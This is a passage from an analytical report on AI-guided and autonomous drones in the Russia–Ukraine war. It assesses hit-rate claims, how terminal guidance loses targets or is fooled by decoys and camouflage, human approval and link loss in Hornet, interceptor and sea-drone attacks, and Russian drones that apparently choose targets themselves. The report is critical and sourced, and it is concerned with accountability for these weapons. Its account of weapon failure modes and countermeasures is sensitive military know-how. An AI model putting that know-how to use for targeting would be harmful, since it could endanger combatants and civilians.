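| Kirichenko | 30–50% | about 80% | 2–3.3 | about 1.3 |
| Nemesis brigade, in UAS Vision | not given | about 50% | – | about 2 |

CSIS describes the improvement as three- to fourfold, which fits only the top of its starting range. A rise from 20% to 70 or 80% is a gain of 3.5 to 4 times, but a rise from 10% to 70% is sevenfold. CSIS also says that one or two drones now achieve what took eight or nine, which implies a larger gain, from about 12% to between 50% and 100%. The interviews evidently produced rough impressions that do not quite agree.

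Much of the difference between the CSIS and Kirichenko figures comes from pilot skill. Operators told CSIS that cheap FPV missions usually have a 10 to 15% success rate, but that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50%, the baseline Kirichenko uses. A module that brings everybody to 80% would multiply a novice's success rate at least fivefold, but an expert's by only 1.6 to 2.7. The modules are therefore most valuable to an army short of experienced pilots, especially since CSIS found that soldiers could learn the autonomous features in a day or less.

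Makers' claims are similar or slightly lower. In April 2026, Ukrainian Armor and The Fourth Law said that a drone carrying the TFL-1 was two to four times as effective (Smith, 2026, *Ukrainian Armor and The Fourth Law collaborate on a new EW-resistant drone*).

The Nemesis figure deserves more weight than its small sample suggests, because it comes from a unit using the module in combat. The same module hit ten times out of ten in early trials, but ten launches cannot establish a 100% hit rate. A module that hit 75% of the time would have about a 6% chance of the same score. The combat sample of twenty uses is also small, and about ten successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 27% to 73%, or between 1.4 and 3.7 drones per hit. Still, a lower hit rate in combat than in trials is what one would expect when the enemy hides, jams and drives away.

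The 80% figure is also doubtful as a general hit rate because terminal guidance can help only drones that get close enough for the pilot to lock on. If a quarter of all drones crash, get lost or are jammed before then, even a perfect module would give a hit rate of 75%. The highest estimates are more plausible if they cover only drones that had locked on, but CSIS does not specify this. A hit also does not always destroy the target. Soldiers expected the drone to strike within a "reasonable radius", so it would probably hit a tank but might miss the weak spot a good pilot would aim for.

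Even a modest gain in hit rate would pay for the equipment. The Fourth Law told Ukrainska Pravda that its first products add 10 to 20% to the cost of a drone. At 20%, the module saves money if the number of drones needed per hit falls by more than a sixth, for example from six to fewer than five. Some units bought such systems and then gave up on them, which suggests that they did not see even that gain.

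### What pilots found in 2025 and 2026

Viktor Sakharchuk, who runs the guidance company Twist Robotics, says AI-guided drones were first used on a large scale in March 2024 and that interest in them collapsed that June. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* (2025), he blames a company that sold cheap kits without training anyone to use them. He sells a competing product, but the article also reports more generally that soldiers paid for upgrades, saw them perform badly and did not want to pay again.

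Pilots were still critical of AI targeting in 2025. Bohdan, who flies for the 110th Mechanized Brigade, called it "raw, unfinished tech" that coped poorly with a vehicle driving over uneven ground. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit in the Khartiia Brigade, said that the software had trouble with trees and could mistake a shiny puddle for a vehicle. When his team attacked a concealed vehicle in the Kharkiv region, it switched on the AI only after the pilots had made the first hit themselves. Volkov said the software was most useful once a target was burning and easy to see.

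Many units preferred to counter jamming with fibre-optic drones, which unwind a thin glass fibre behind them so that the pilot keeps a clear picture and full control through any amount of radio noise. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chair of Ukraine's AI committee, called this "far more effective" than AI targeting. The cable has drawbacks, but it leaves a person in control until impact.

These complaints are hard to reconcile with an 80% success rate, though the complaints and the figure may describe different products. Lipa's attack, also by the Khartiia Brigade, was on a building, which doesn't move and is hard to confuse with a puddle. Versions also change quickly, so a module that failed against a truck in spring 2025 might have hit one by autumn. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, a Reuters report from November 2025, describes a pilot called Mex hitting a tank with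 a drone of this kind.

Accounts from 2026 describe drones that have become better at following targets but are still poor at finding them. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press, in *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, that AI-assisted drones in battlefield tests regularly failed to detect Russian tanks that pilots could see. "Our training models are not good right now," the officer said, but expected them to improve. Ukraine's defence ministry says its Avengers software, which scans video streams for Russian equipment, detects 70% of the equipment shown. The ministry does not say how often the software mistakes other objects for equipment.

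Dmitry Kuzyakin, a Russian designer whose centre develops drones, reached much the same conclusion in Life.ru's *Танк в кустах — тупик для робота* (2026). He argued that a neural network can recognise a vehicle, but an experienced pilot can work out from indirect signs where one is hidden. Opposing sides in a war have little reason to coordinate their complaints, so their agreement is fairly convincing.

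### How the software loses its target

When a truck drives under trees, the software no longer has a matching patch to follow and can at best estimate from the truck's speed where the truck should come out. If the driver stops under the trees, the estimate is wrong. A pilot could circle and wait, but a drone already in its dive has only seconds.

A worse mistake is to switch to another object. If two similar trucks pass each other, the software may find that the wrong one is the better match in the next frame. The drone then attacks a vehicle that nobody chose, possibly a civilian one. The New York Times watched the Underdog chase a car through half an hour of evasive turns without losing it, but the chase took place in daylight and open country, with no other vehicles that the software could have confused with the car.

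Distance makes both errors more likely. If the camera's view is 1,000 metres wide at the target and the image is 1,000 pixels across, a truck 6 metres long covers six pixels, or 12 at half the distance. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press that detection becomes much less reliable when the target is only a few pixels in size. Locking on early avoids more of the jamming but gives the software fewer pixels to work with. Better cameras help, but they make an expendable drone more expensive.

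Both armies put out decoys such as inflatable tanks and dummy guns, and software that follows whatever the pilot selected will follow a decoy too. Recognition software might detect the difference. A CSIS study reports that it can counter decoys that fool the human eye, but also lists decoys among the main problems for target recognition. Changing a real target's appearance can also prevent recognition. After Ukrainian drones attacked Russian air bases in June 2025, the Russians put tyres and new paint on their aircraft to make them look less like the images in the drones' software.

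The founder of the German company Lancelot Systems told Euromaidan Press that the company's model identifies Russian targets with "over 80% certainty", and showed vehicles on a screen with a score above each. Each score is the software's own estimate for one image. It does not mean that 80% of the identifications are right unless somebody has checked the scores against known targets.

### The last moment to call off an attack

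While the link works, the pilot can usually still intervene after the drone locks onto a target. NORDA's test pilot let the drone dive at a car, took back control just short of the windscreen and flew away, then did it again. Users of the VGI-9 can make small corrections during the final approach.

Once the link is gone, nobody can call off the attack. The module is designed to keep the drone going without it. Designers could make the drone turn away when it loses contact, but then a jammer would protect the target as well as it did before drones had the module.

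A drone flying at 100 km/h covers about 28 metres a second. If the pilot locks on from 1,000 metres and a jammer cuts the link at 300, the pilot has about 25 seconds to change the decision, and no one can change it in the last 11 seconds. A signal delay of two to three seconds shortens the useful time further, since the drone is 55 to 85 metres closer to the target than the picture shows. If a hill blocks the link as soon as the dive begins, the pilot cannot reverse the decision to lock on, even if a civilian then walks up to the target vehicle.

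### One click against a Shahed

Time is even shorter in air defence. Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with large numbers of Shaheds, long-range attack drones of Iranian design. The newer jet-powered versions reach 500 to 600 km/h, or 8 to 10 km a minute. Ukraine began using piloted interceptor drones against them in August 2025. By June 2026, interceptors had made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type drones, according to Varenikova (2026).

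That month Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, announced that a new interceptor had destroyed a Shahed in the Kharkiv region with 95% of the engagement automated, from launch to impact. According to Fedorov, as reported in Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026), an operator selects the Shahed in the control software with one click, and the interceptor flies towards it. Near the target, the software recognises the Shahed in the camera image and steers the interceptor into it.

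With the one remaining click, the operator chose the target and approved the attack. Because a person selected the target, the interceptor would fall outside the US definition of an autonomous weapon. It depends more on software than a drone with pixel lock does, because the operator picks the target on a display and the interceptor's software then has to find it again. If a friendly drone were flying nearby, the software would have to distinguish it from the target. It is unclear from Fedorov's description whether the operator could still stop the interceptor after the click.

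The 95% is also undefined. It probably refers to a share of tasks rather than time, because one click takes far less than 5% of a flight. It is not a success rate, which would require the number of failed attempts. The one interception shows only that the system can work. The same article says Ukraine intercepts 95% of Russian Shaheds, but that separate figure covers all of Ukraine's defences.

The announcement does show progress. In the BBC's November 2025 article *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, a Ukrainian deputy defence minister said that fully automated interceptors did not exist yet, though some devices had part of the technology.

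### Comparable Russian drones

Russia also has drones that finish an attack after losing the link to their operator. A Russian operator with the call sign Poet told state media that the operator locks on to the target and the drone completes the attack even without a signal (Алешин (2026), in *Оператор БПЛА "Востока" рассказал, как ИИ помогает дронам атаковать цели*). Kateryna Stepanenko, who studies Russia at the Institute for the Study of War in Washington, gave Euromaidan Press a matching account, in which the operator still determines the target.

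The evidence is mixed on whether the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition, uses AI to guide its final approach. Breaking Defense reported in 2025 that Russia had introduced this guidance and then apparently abandoned it. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, published in 2026, cites a Lancet operator who can switch on a feature called "Ira" that takes over near the target. But Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of a Lancet attacking a Ukrainian sea drone thought the Lancet's flight path looked like a human pilot's.

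Two other Russian drones seem to go further and choose targets themselves. CSIS judges that one of them, the V2U, is "likely" fully autonomous. Ukrainian technicians who examined captured V2Us found computers capable of running recognition software but no equipment through which an operator could control the drones. The lack of control equipment is strong evidence that nobody steers the V2U in flight, but weaker evidence that it selects its own targets, because a drone without a control link could also fly to preset coordinates. CSIS therefore also relies on the V2U's behaviour in combat, including apparently independent choices of target.

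The other is the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone. On 6 July 2026, Molniyas attacked a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators told The New York Times that the drones had cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas, and were not transmitting. They said they had read the code in the drone that killed the three people and found the types of target it had been trained to attack. They believe an operator programmed the drones to fly to the station, where the software chose something to hit, such as propane tanks.

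If so, people chose to attack a petrol station and software chose the exact point of impact. The drone would still count as an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, because its users did not know precisely what it would strike. The physical evidence is good but comes through one side in the war. Reporters photographed the computers in two similar drones, but the published article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people.

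Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe the three deaths were the first Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. That may be wrong, since CSIS also mentions civilian casualties from the V2U.

Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Ukraine's president, told an interviewer in September that Russia had overtaken Ukraine by putting AI on its cheapest drone along the whole front (Gwara Media, 2026). He has an interest in urging Ukraine to spend more, but he is also one of the country's best-known specialists in electronic warfare.

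Meduza reports that Fedorov said Ukrainian forces were testing drones in occupied Crimea that select targets independently. It knew of no reported deaths from those attacks. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, has claimed that Ukraine once tested drones that were allowed to choose and kill targets on their own. The government has not confirmed this, and its official position is that a human must decide (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

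## The Hornet drone against moving vehicles behind the Russian front

Piloted quadcopters can hit vehicles up to about 30 km behind the front line. Russian supply trucks were much safer beyond that range until early 2026, when Ukraine began attacking them with cheap fixed-wing drones. One of these is the Hornet, a loitering munition with a wingspan of about 2 metres. A defence source told Janes, a military reference publisher, that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, or about 110 a day (Rozouvan, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, 2026). Most of the strikes used AI guidance.

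The total comes from a single unnamed source. Janes also places the targets "inside Russia", whereas published videos and interviews mostly concern roads in Russian-occupied Ukraine. But the number is plausible because the Hornet costs so little. At The Kyiv Independent's figure of $5,000 each, 10,000 Hornets cost $50 million. *Ukraine’s drone campaign is dismantling Russia’s military supply network* (2026), a study by the conflict-monitoring group ACLED, gives a price of $2 million for a Storm Shadow cruise missile, so the same money would buy about 25 of them. Eric Schmidt's company Perennial Autonomy makes both the Hornet and the Bumblebee.

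### A mission from launch to attack

The basic Hornet has a range of 50 km. The Azov corps of Ukraine's National Guard modified the propulsion and added satellite links, including SpaceX's Starlink, and now claims a range of up to 250 km. According to an officer who works on the corps' drones, interviewed in *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* (Altman, 2026), each unit gets its own section of road. Intelligence staff set priorities, such as a certain type of vehicle carrying a certain type of cargo, and the crews send drones out "in hunting mode".

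Hunting for vehicles makes sense at 150 km because a sighting made before launch is of little use by the time the drone arrives. *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026), an article based largely on Russian examinations of wreckage, puts the Hornet's cruising speed at 100 to 120 km/h. At that speed it takes 75 to 90 minutes to fly 150 km, and a truck travelling at 60 km/h would cover 75 to 90 km in that time. A drone that searches a busy road only has to find a suitable truck when it gets there, so nobody knows at launch which vehicle it will hit.

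The crew launches the Hornet from a catapult. Jammers often block or fake satellite navigation signals along the way, so mid-range drones need another way to find their position. RBC-Ukraine's *AI drones behind severing of key Crimea supply routes, says Defense Ministry* (2026) reports the Ukrainian defence ministry's explanation that cameras film the ground and software compares the roads, rivers and outlines of objects below with satellite images stored on board. The best match gives the drone's position.

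The software has to keep doing this because small errors add up. If the drone's estimate of the wind is wrong by 1 metre per second, it will be 3.6 km off course after an hour. Frequent matches also make the next match easier. One minute after its last fix, this drone is within 60 metres of its estimated position, so the software only has to compare the view with a small part of the map. After ten minutes the error could be 600 metres, which makes the area to check 100 times as large and more likely to contain several crossroads or fields that look alike.

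According to the ministry, an operator controls the drone until it reaches a designated square on the map, where automatic control begins. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* describes the same handover. The software takes over much earlier than in most quadcopter attacks, where the pilot first locks on to a particular vehicle. The Hornet's software searches the video, recognises a type of equipment, marks it and steers the dive.

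That account covers mid-range drones in general, and its main example is an air-defence position, so Hornets used against trucks may work somewhat differently. It also leaves out the approval step Shumlianskyi describes, in which the Hornet's operator sees on-screen prompts showing the types of target the software has found, then decides which to attack.

The decision can be quick. The cameras usually let the drone lock on from 300 to 500 metres, and at 110 km/h it covers 500 metres in about 16 seconds. If the battery allows, the operator can presumably fly the drone past and circle back for a better look. In a dive at its top speed of 200 km/h, the drone covers 300 to 500 metres in 5 to 9 seconds.

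### What the drone can do and what the unit allows

Janes' reference work credits the Hornet with "autonomous detection, tracking, and engagement of targets". The Azov officer also said that the drone can recognise and attack a target with nobody involved, but that the corps does not want to rely too heavily on AI. The officer told Altman that the final decision belongs "exclusively" to the operator, which is a rule for using the drone rather than a limit on what it can do.

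The rule may be looser than it sounds. Shortly before saying "exclusively", the officer said that a person "usually" makes the decision, and that the whole process can run without people "if necessary". The officer also valued the automation because it lets a crew launch several drones at once. If one operator supervises four Hornets and two find trucks at the same moment, the operator has to rush one decision or let a truck go.

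The US definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon can do once activated, so it appears to cover the Hornet even if a person approves every strike. Under the ICRC's definition, the Hornet could count as autonomous on one flight and not on the next, depending on whether an operator chose the vehicle. A unit could also stop requiring a person's approval at any time without altering the drone. Outsiders would struggle to notice, because Azov's videos show a red square around a truck but not whether a person or the drone chose it.

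Other evidence suggests that people normally choose the targets while the link works. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, on trials of automatic guidance against moving vehicles, repeats the official position that a human decides on each strike. Russian photographs of Hornet wreckage show antennas in the wings, whereas Ukrainian investigators found none on the Molniya drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia. A source close to the manufacturer told Janes that the Bumblebee is "intentionally built to not be fully autonomous" (Rozouvan, 2026, *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine*). That is evidence about only one of the company's products, and the Hornet flies much farther and has more need to work alone.

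Two Russian statements seem relevant to whether the Hornet chooses its own targets, but neither settles it. A security source told the state news agency Tass that most of the Ukrainian drones attacking Russia fly pre-programmed routes by themselves, which concerns navigation rather than the choice of target. Dmitry Kuzyakin, the Russian drone designer, dismissed the Hornet's "smart AI" as preset algorithms for navigation and recognition, according to Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026). But preset software that recognises a truck could also attack it without human approval.

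### If the link fails

The effect of losing contact depends on how far the mission has got.

| When the link fails | What the drone can do | What Azov's rule implies |
|---|---|---|
| On the way to the search area | Follow its route by matching images | There is nothing to approve yet |
| During the search, before anyone has chosen a vehicle | Recognise a vehicle and attack it | The drone must not attack |
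| After an operator has chosen a vehicle | Complete the attack | The attack continues, and nobody can call it off |

The rule is hardest to keep if the pilot loses contact with the drone during the search. By then the drone has flown for more than an hour and will probably be lost whether or not it attacks, but an attack might destroy a fuel tanker. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War says that the Hornet can recognise a Russian truck or armoured vehicle and select its own target without a connection to the pilot. This makes it resistant to jamming, but Barros adds that the precise role of AI remains unclear.

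Shumlianskyi reports that the Hornet has a programmable self-destruct mode. A unit could perhaps use it to stop a drone that had lost contact, but it is unknown whether any unit does. *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026), a France 24 investigation republished by Modern Ghana, reports that Perennial Autonomy declined to comment on how the drone is piloted and that the Ukrainian army did not answer questions.

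The problem may arise less often than it does with quadcopters. Hills are less likely to block a satellite link than a pilot's radio signal, and the Azov officer estimated that jamming makes up only about 10% of the effort to stop drones. The Zozulia, a heavier Ukrainian attack drone used in the south, relies on a satellite link throughout its flight, and its operators work from a control room that can be anywhere in Ukraine (Farrell, 2026, *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea’s highways*). Human approval is therefore practical far behind the front, at least while the connection holds.

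### The campaign against supply trucks

According to one account circulating online, the Azov corps has hit over 270 trucks and tankers since early May 2026 and cut road traffic by 71%. Neither figure appears in the officer's interview.

The 71% figure comes from Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate organisation. UNN's *Occupiers have banned military cargo traffic on the highway to Crimea* quotes his figures for the occupied stretch of the R-280 highway, which runs along the Sea of Azov towards Crimea.

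| Vehicles per day | Earlier level | Early June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo vehicles | 3,800 | 1,100 | −71% |
| Other vehicles | 7,200 | 5,400 | −25% |
| All traffic | 11,000 | 6,500 | −41% |

Cargo traffic thus fell by 71%, and total traffic by 41%. According to Ukrainian News' *Russians ban movement of military trucks through land corridor to Crimea*, Brovdi attributed the numbers to "official data" but did not say whose data they were or how the vehicles were counted. He also credited several forces, including the National Guard (to which Azov belongs), army aviation and the security service.

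The 270 figure most closely matches a tally in Meduza's *For years Ukrainian strikes stalled within a few kilometers of the front* (2026), which says analysts had established the locations of only 270 strikes on trucks since January. That tally includes strikes by any Ukrainian unit, not just Azov, and doesn't show how many trucks were destroyed. *No fuel, no weapons*, by Lister, Tarasova-Markina and colleagues, gives an apparently earlier count of about 150 located strikes on vehicles, most of them since the start of May.

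Militarnyi's *1st Azov Corps in Mariupol Begins Destroying Russian Logistics With Hornet Drones* (2026) reports that Azov used Hornets for strikes on these roads around Mariupol in May, with patrols up to 160 km behind the front. But the corps also used Darts drones and types it would not name, and The Insider cites an estimate that Ukraine has at least 14 kinds of mid-range attack drone, so the Hornet's share of the damage is unknown.

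The drones probably reduced traffic mainly by deterring Russia from using the road. Clément Molin, a French analyst, estimated that videos from 48 days showed about 500 damaged trucks, or roughly ten a day. Brovdi's figures imply 2,700 fewer cargo vehicles a day on the R-280 alone. Even if most strikes never appeared in a video, destroyed trucks could account for only a small part of that drop.

Russian restrictions explain some of the rest. From 21 May the occupation authorities limited traffic on the part of the road in Kherson region, with exemptions for military freight, fuel, medicines and some food, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia restricts traffic on road along Sea of Azov* (2026). From 7 June a Russian commander banned all military cargo from the highway. According to an order quoted by Litnarovych (2026) in *Ukrainian Drones Cut Cargo Traffic on Russia’s Crimea Supply Route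 by 71%*, the ban was meant to prevent further losses of people and vehicles. If the order is genuine, it is better evidence of the campaign's effect than the traffic figures, because the Russian army itself blamed the strikes.

Supplies may not have fallen as much as traffic on the road, though, because the order sent military cargo onto bypass roads. Brovdi cautioned that the collapse in traffic was "not a blockade". ACLED found that Ukrainian attacks followed the cargo onto side roads, railways and eventually ships. It recorded 361 attacks in the road corridor between January and June, whose targets included trucks, bridges and air defences.

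Reports about the other traffic also conflict. The Guardian, as cited by RBC-Ukraine, reported that civilian traffic had almost ceased since late May, but by Brovdi's figures, 5,400 vehicles a day were not carrying cargo. The two may describe different stretches of road.

The Hornet's hit rate is even less certain. A Russian Telegram channel put its success rate above 80%. At 110 a day, Ukraine would use about 5,200 Hornets in 48 days. Even if Hornets had caused all the damage Molin counted, that would be one damaged truck for every ten drones. This comparison can't disprove the 80% figure, because the periods overlap only partly, Hornets also attack other targets, and many strikes go unpublished, but the public record doesn't support the figure either. Shumlianskyi mentions misses in which the automatic dive failed to allow for small obstacles.

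Russia has tried to stop the drones with nets, interceptor drones and gunners carrying shotguns. The Azov officer said the gunners stood every 50 metres along critical roads. Guarding the whole 700 km highway that way would take 14,000 people at a time. In late September Ukraine was still hunting trucks with drones every day, although Farrell thought it could lose its advantage.

### Telling a military truck from a civilian one

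The ministry says its software can distinguish types of equipment by silhouette, and real equipment from decoys by shape, texture and engine heat. The Hornets that Shumlianskyi describes have two daytime cameras, which cannot detect engine heat, though Russian sources began reporting an experimental thermal camera in early spring.

For some targets, such as air-defence launchers, recognising the type is nearly enough, because civilians do not own them. But a tanker taking fuel to an artillery brigade may look just like one supplying a petrol station. The Azov officer listed "long haulers with trailers" among the vehicles that carry Russian supplies far behind the front. Whether a truck is a legitimate target under the law depends on its use, which may not be clear from its shape. Russian forces also reportedly disguise military vehicles as civilian trucks and move fuel in civilian transport.

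The share of trucks that are military also affects how often a strike would hit the wrong one. Suppose that 60 of 100 trucks carry military cargo, and an order then moves 50 of those 60 to side roads. Only 10 of the 50 remaining trucks, or 20%, are military. Software would recognise trucks as well as before, but four in five of those it selected would be non-military, up from two in five. The real proportions are unknown, but Russia's June ban should have reduced the military share. Civilians moved to other roads as well. When Russia closed one section of the coastal highway, drivers had to detour through a village where trucks were already stuck, according to Euromaidan Press.

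Telling these trucks apart therefore depends heavily on intelligence and the operator. Analysts might know, for example, that a convoy has left an ammunition depot, and the operator might see military markings. Some Russian trucks now have zebra-like stripes meant to confuse recognition software, but a person watching the video could probably tell from the stripes that the truck is military.

A Hornet may hit something other than the approved vehicle. In some cases the drone changed its target and attacked infantry, which Shumlianskyi takes as a sign that soldiers may also be on its list of priority targets. The operator could have made the switch, but if the software did, the drone attacked people whom nobody had selected.

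There are no separate public figures for casualties caused by the Hornet. UN News (2026) reports that UN monitors verified fewer civilian casualties in occupied territory in 2026 than in 2025. Russia said that 250 civilians were killed and 1,596 injured on its territory in the first half of 2026, an increase of 121% on a year earlier. Russia's total doesn't show how many of them were on the roads the Hornets patrolled, most of which are in occupied Ukraine.

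Drones with live video also hit civilians before the truck campaign. From February 2022 to April 2025, short-range drones killed at least 395 civilians and injured 2,635, according to UN News' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025). About 11% of these casualties, or roughly 330 people, were in occupied territory, where drones struck public transport and clearly marked ambulances.

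The UN's human rights monitors in Ukraine (HRMMU) had trouble investigating such attacks. Their report *Deadly drones* (2025) explains that they reviewed more than 100 videos from Russian drones in Kherson region, but that Ukrainian footage from occupied territory was not public. Azov now publishes videos of Hornet strikes, which gives investigators more evidence. However, the corps chooses which videos to release, and aerial footage will often not show what a truck was carrying.

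## Ukraine's sea drones against ships in the Black Sea

Ukraine has almost no conventional navy and attacks Russian ships with uncrewed surface vessels carrying explosives. Group 13, a unit of Ukraine's military intelligence agency, operates the Magura boats, and the Security Service of Ukraine (SSU), the domestic intelligence agency, operates the Sea Baby. Ukrainian officials increasingly mention AI when they present these boats, but published accounts of the attacks mostly describe people steering the boats by video. The boats seem to have much less autonomy than the Hornet.

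### Steering from hundreds of kilometres away

The Magura V5, the version built to ram ships, is about 5.5 metres long. One of its pilots told Ataman, Pleitgen and Tarasova-Markina (*A Ukrainian pilot outlines how drones powered by jet skis*) that it has a range of around 800 km and carries 250 kg of explosives. At the cruising speed of 40 km/h given in *Ukraine Develops Aquatic Drones*, it would take 20 hours to cover that range. Ukrainska Pravda's *Target and eliminate* (2024) describes operators sitting in Kyiv for a day or two at a desk with two computers and a control panel.

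The boat sends video to its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal and receives commands the same way. Sidharth Kaushal, a researcher quoted in RUSI's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Ukraine* (2025), says operators also use the video to classify targets. This lets a person judge whether a distant shape is a warship or a freighter.

The long crossing is the most automated part of the mission. The crew can program the route in advance, though the pilot said that someone watches the boat throughout and that pilots often steer the final run by hand. The autopilot can also make tight turns at speed. None of this requires software that recognises ships, because a boat can follow a route using only its position and heading.

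Ships are also easier than trucks to hit using delayed video. During a two-second lag, a ship moving at 15 knots travels about 15 metres, a small fraction of the length of a large landing ship. With the same lag, a quadcopter pilot may be aiming several truck lengths behind a moving truck. This may be one reason terminal guidance has had a smaller role at sea.

### Several boats against one ship

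Warships shoot back and manoeuvre, so Group 13 attacks them with several boats. A Magura developer told Ukrainska Pravda in 2024 that the boats usually attacked in groups of more than five, each with its own role. The first boats usually try to stop the ship, and the others then try to sink it. In Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *The first drone is a “bully”* (2024), Group 13's commander, known as Thirteen, says that it doesn't matter where the first boat hits as long as it starts the fight. Ten boats attacked the missile ship *Ivanovets* in February 2024, and six hit it, according to the pilot interviewed by Ataman and colleagues.

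*Ukraine Develops Aquatic Drones* states that three to five Maguras can surround a ship autonomously. In the unit's own accounts, the operators play a much larger role. In February 2024, a group of Maguras was hunting another target when new intelligence showed the landing ship *Tsezar Kunikov* heading towards them. Operators quickly redirected the boats and sank the ship, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *The war at sea rages on* (2025).

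The following month, the patrol ship *Sergei Kotov* tried to escape by manoeuvring between civilian vessels, but five boats immobilised and sank it. Software that could tell a warship from merchant ships would have been valuable here, but Thirteen mentions none when describing the hunt, either at that briefing or in an interview with Solohub for the American broadcaster PBS.

### When the link drops

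A lost link may only delay a sea drone's attack, because the boat stays afloat, whereas a quadcopter that loses contact with its pilot in a dive has only seconds left in the air.

In May 2023, Magura sea drones attacked the Russian spy ship *Ivan Khurs* north-east of the Bosphorus. A Ukrainian general with the alias Borets told Ukrainska Pravda that the connection failed when the ship was nearly 100 metres away. The operators could not see or steer, and the ship's crew began firing. Once the link returned, the drones pursued the ship for more than six hours. Some ran out of fuel and others were damaged, but Borets says they eventually reached it.

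At 40 km/h, a boat covers 100 metres in nine seconds. Even basic software that tracked the ship in the camera image might have completed the attack without the operators. These boats evidently had no such software, or it did not work. The Magura may have changed since 2023, but this incident is much better evidence of what it could do at the time than a general claim about autonomy.

The chase was possible partly because a ship is hard to hide at sea. At 15 knots it travels less than 5 km in ten minutes, and in clear weather a camera 1 metre above the water can see the top of a 20-metre-high ship from almost 20 km away. An operator who regains the picture after such a gap therefore has a good chance of finding the ship again, though without the advantage of surprise.

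A prolonged loss of connection can end a mission. Ukraine's first sea drone attack on Sevastopol, in September 2022, failed because Starlink did not work in Crimea. The Magura's developers have since duplicated nearly all its communication and control functions, so a backup channel can take over.

It is unclear whether the boats stop, continue along their route or destroy themselves if every channel fails. *Ukraine unveils upgraded sea drone for Black Sea strike missions* (Lukatsky and Gatopoulos, 2025) reports that the newer Sea Baby has self-destruct systems to prevent capture, but the SSU has not explained what triggers them. An abandoned boat full of explosives endangers other ships much as a drifting mine does.

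Operators can call off an attack late in the approach as long as the link works. At 40 km/h, a boat 1 km from a ship takes 90 seconds to reach it. Some boats can also return for another mission. SSU's *Legendary Sea Baby drone handed over to Museum* describes one that came back badly damaged after a fight with Russian aircraft in December 2024.

Russia's attack boats also seem to depend on a link to their operators. In June 2026 Ukraine destroyed three that carried Starlink terminals, although SpaceX had cut off unauthorised Russian use in February. Serhii Beskrestnov, the Ukrainian technology adviser, said Russia had no other way to control such boats at long range, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's sea drones run on smuggled Starlink*. The Maritime Executive reports that both sides are also experimenting with control through fibre-optic cable. They would have less reason to do this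 if their boats could reliably find and attack ships on their own.

### What the SSU announced in October 2025

On 22 October 2025 the SSU presented two new versions of the Sea Baby, one with a machine gun and one with a rocket launcher. Brigadier General Ivan Lukashevych said the new vessels had AI-assisted friend-or-foe targeting, as Lukatsky and Gatopoulos reported from a demonstration. The agency's written announcement (SSU, 2025) lists a stabilised machine-gun mount with "an auto-capture and target recognition system", but does not mention AI or an ability to tell friend from foe.

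Stabilisation is automatic but doesn't require AI. Sensors measure how the boat rolls, and motors turn the gun the opposite way. Without this correction, a roll of one degree would move the aim by almost 9 metres at a range of 500 metres. Auto-capture presumably keeps the gun pointed at a target once the system has locked on to it. Only target recognition requires software to classify objects.

The written announcement describes recognition as part of the gun mount, not as a way of steering the boat into a ship. In a group attack, it could, for example, warn an operator that the gun is pointing at another Ukrainian boat. Naval News' *Ukraine unveils Sea Baby USV armed with rockets and machine gun* calls the mount remote-controlled, which suggests a person still fires it. The crew works from a van with a bank of screens.

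The friend-or-foe function has not mattered in any documented attack. The SSU says the new boats have taken part in successful missions, but its only named example is the attack on the Crimean bridge on 3 June 2025. The boats delivered explosives that the SSU then used against the bridge's supports, and finding the bridge did not require software that can tell friend from foe.

OECD's *Ukraine Deploys AI-Enabled Sea Drones in Black Sea Attacks* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, treats damage to Russian ships and the bridge as "direct harm from AI-enabled military systems". The entry, which was written by AI, bases this on the fact that the boats have AI targeting and have done damage. It does not show that the boats' AI contributed to any of the attacks.

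Thirteen gave the clearest statement about current use in December 2025, when he told AP (*As sea drones force Russia to retreat*) that searching for targets was "part operator, part AI". The Magura therefore has some AI assistance, perhaps software that marks possible ships in the video. He expected only future drones to search independently and distinguish civilian ships from military ones. He speaks only for Group 13, and the competing SSU may have gone further with AI.

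### Two tanker attacks and a sunken corvette

On 28 November 2025, explosions hit two empty tankers, the *Kairos* and the *Virat*, off Turkey's Black Sea coast as they sailed to Russian ports. An official from the Security Service of Ukraine (SSU) provided a video and said the attackers had used Sea Baby naval drones, according to AP's *Ukraine’s naval drones strike Russian oil tankers in the Black Sea* (2025). Ukraine's responsibility is therefore fairly clear, but accounts of the damage differ. The SSU said both ships had suffered "critical damage" and were effectively out of service, Lloyd's List reports.

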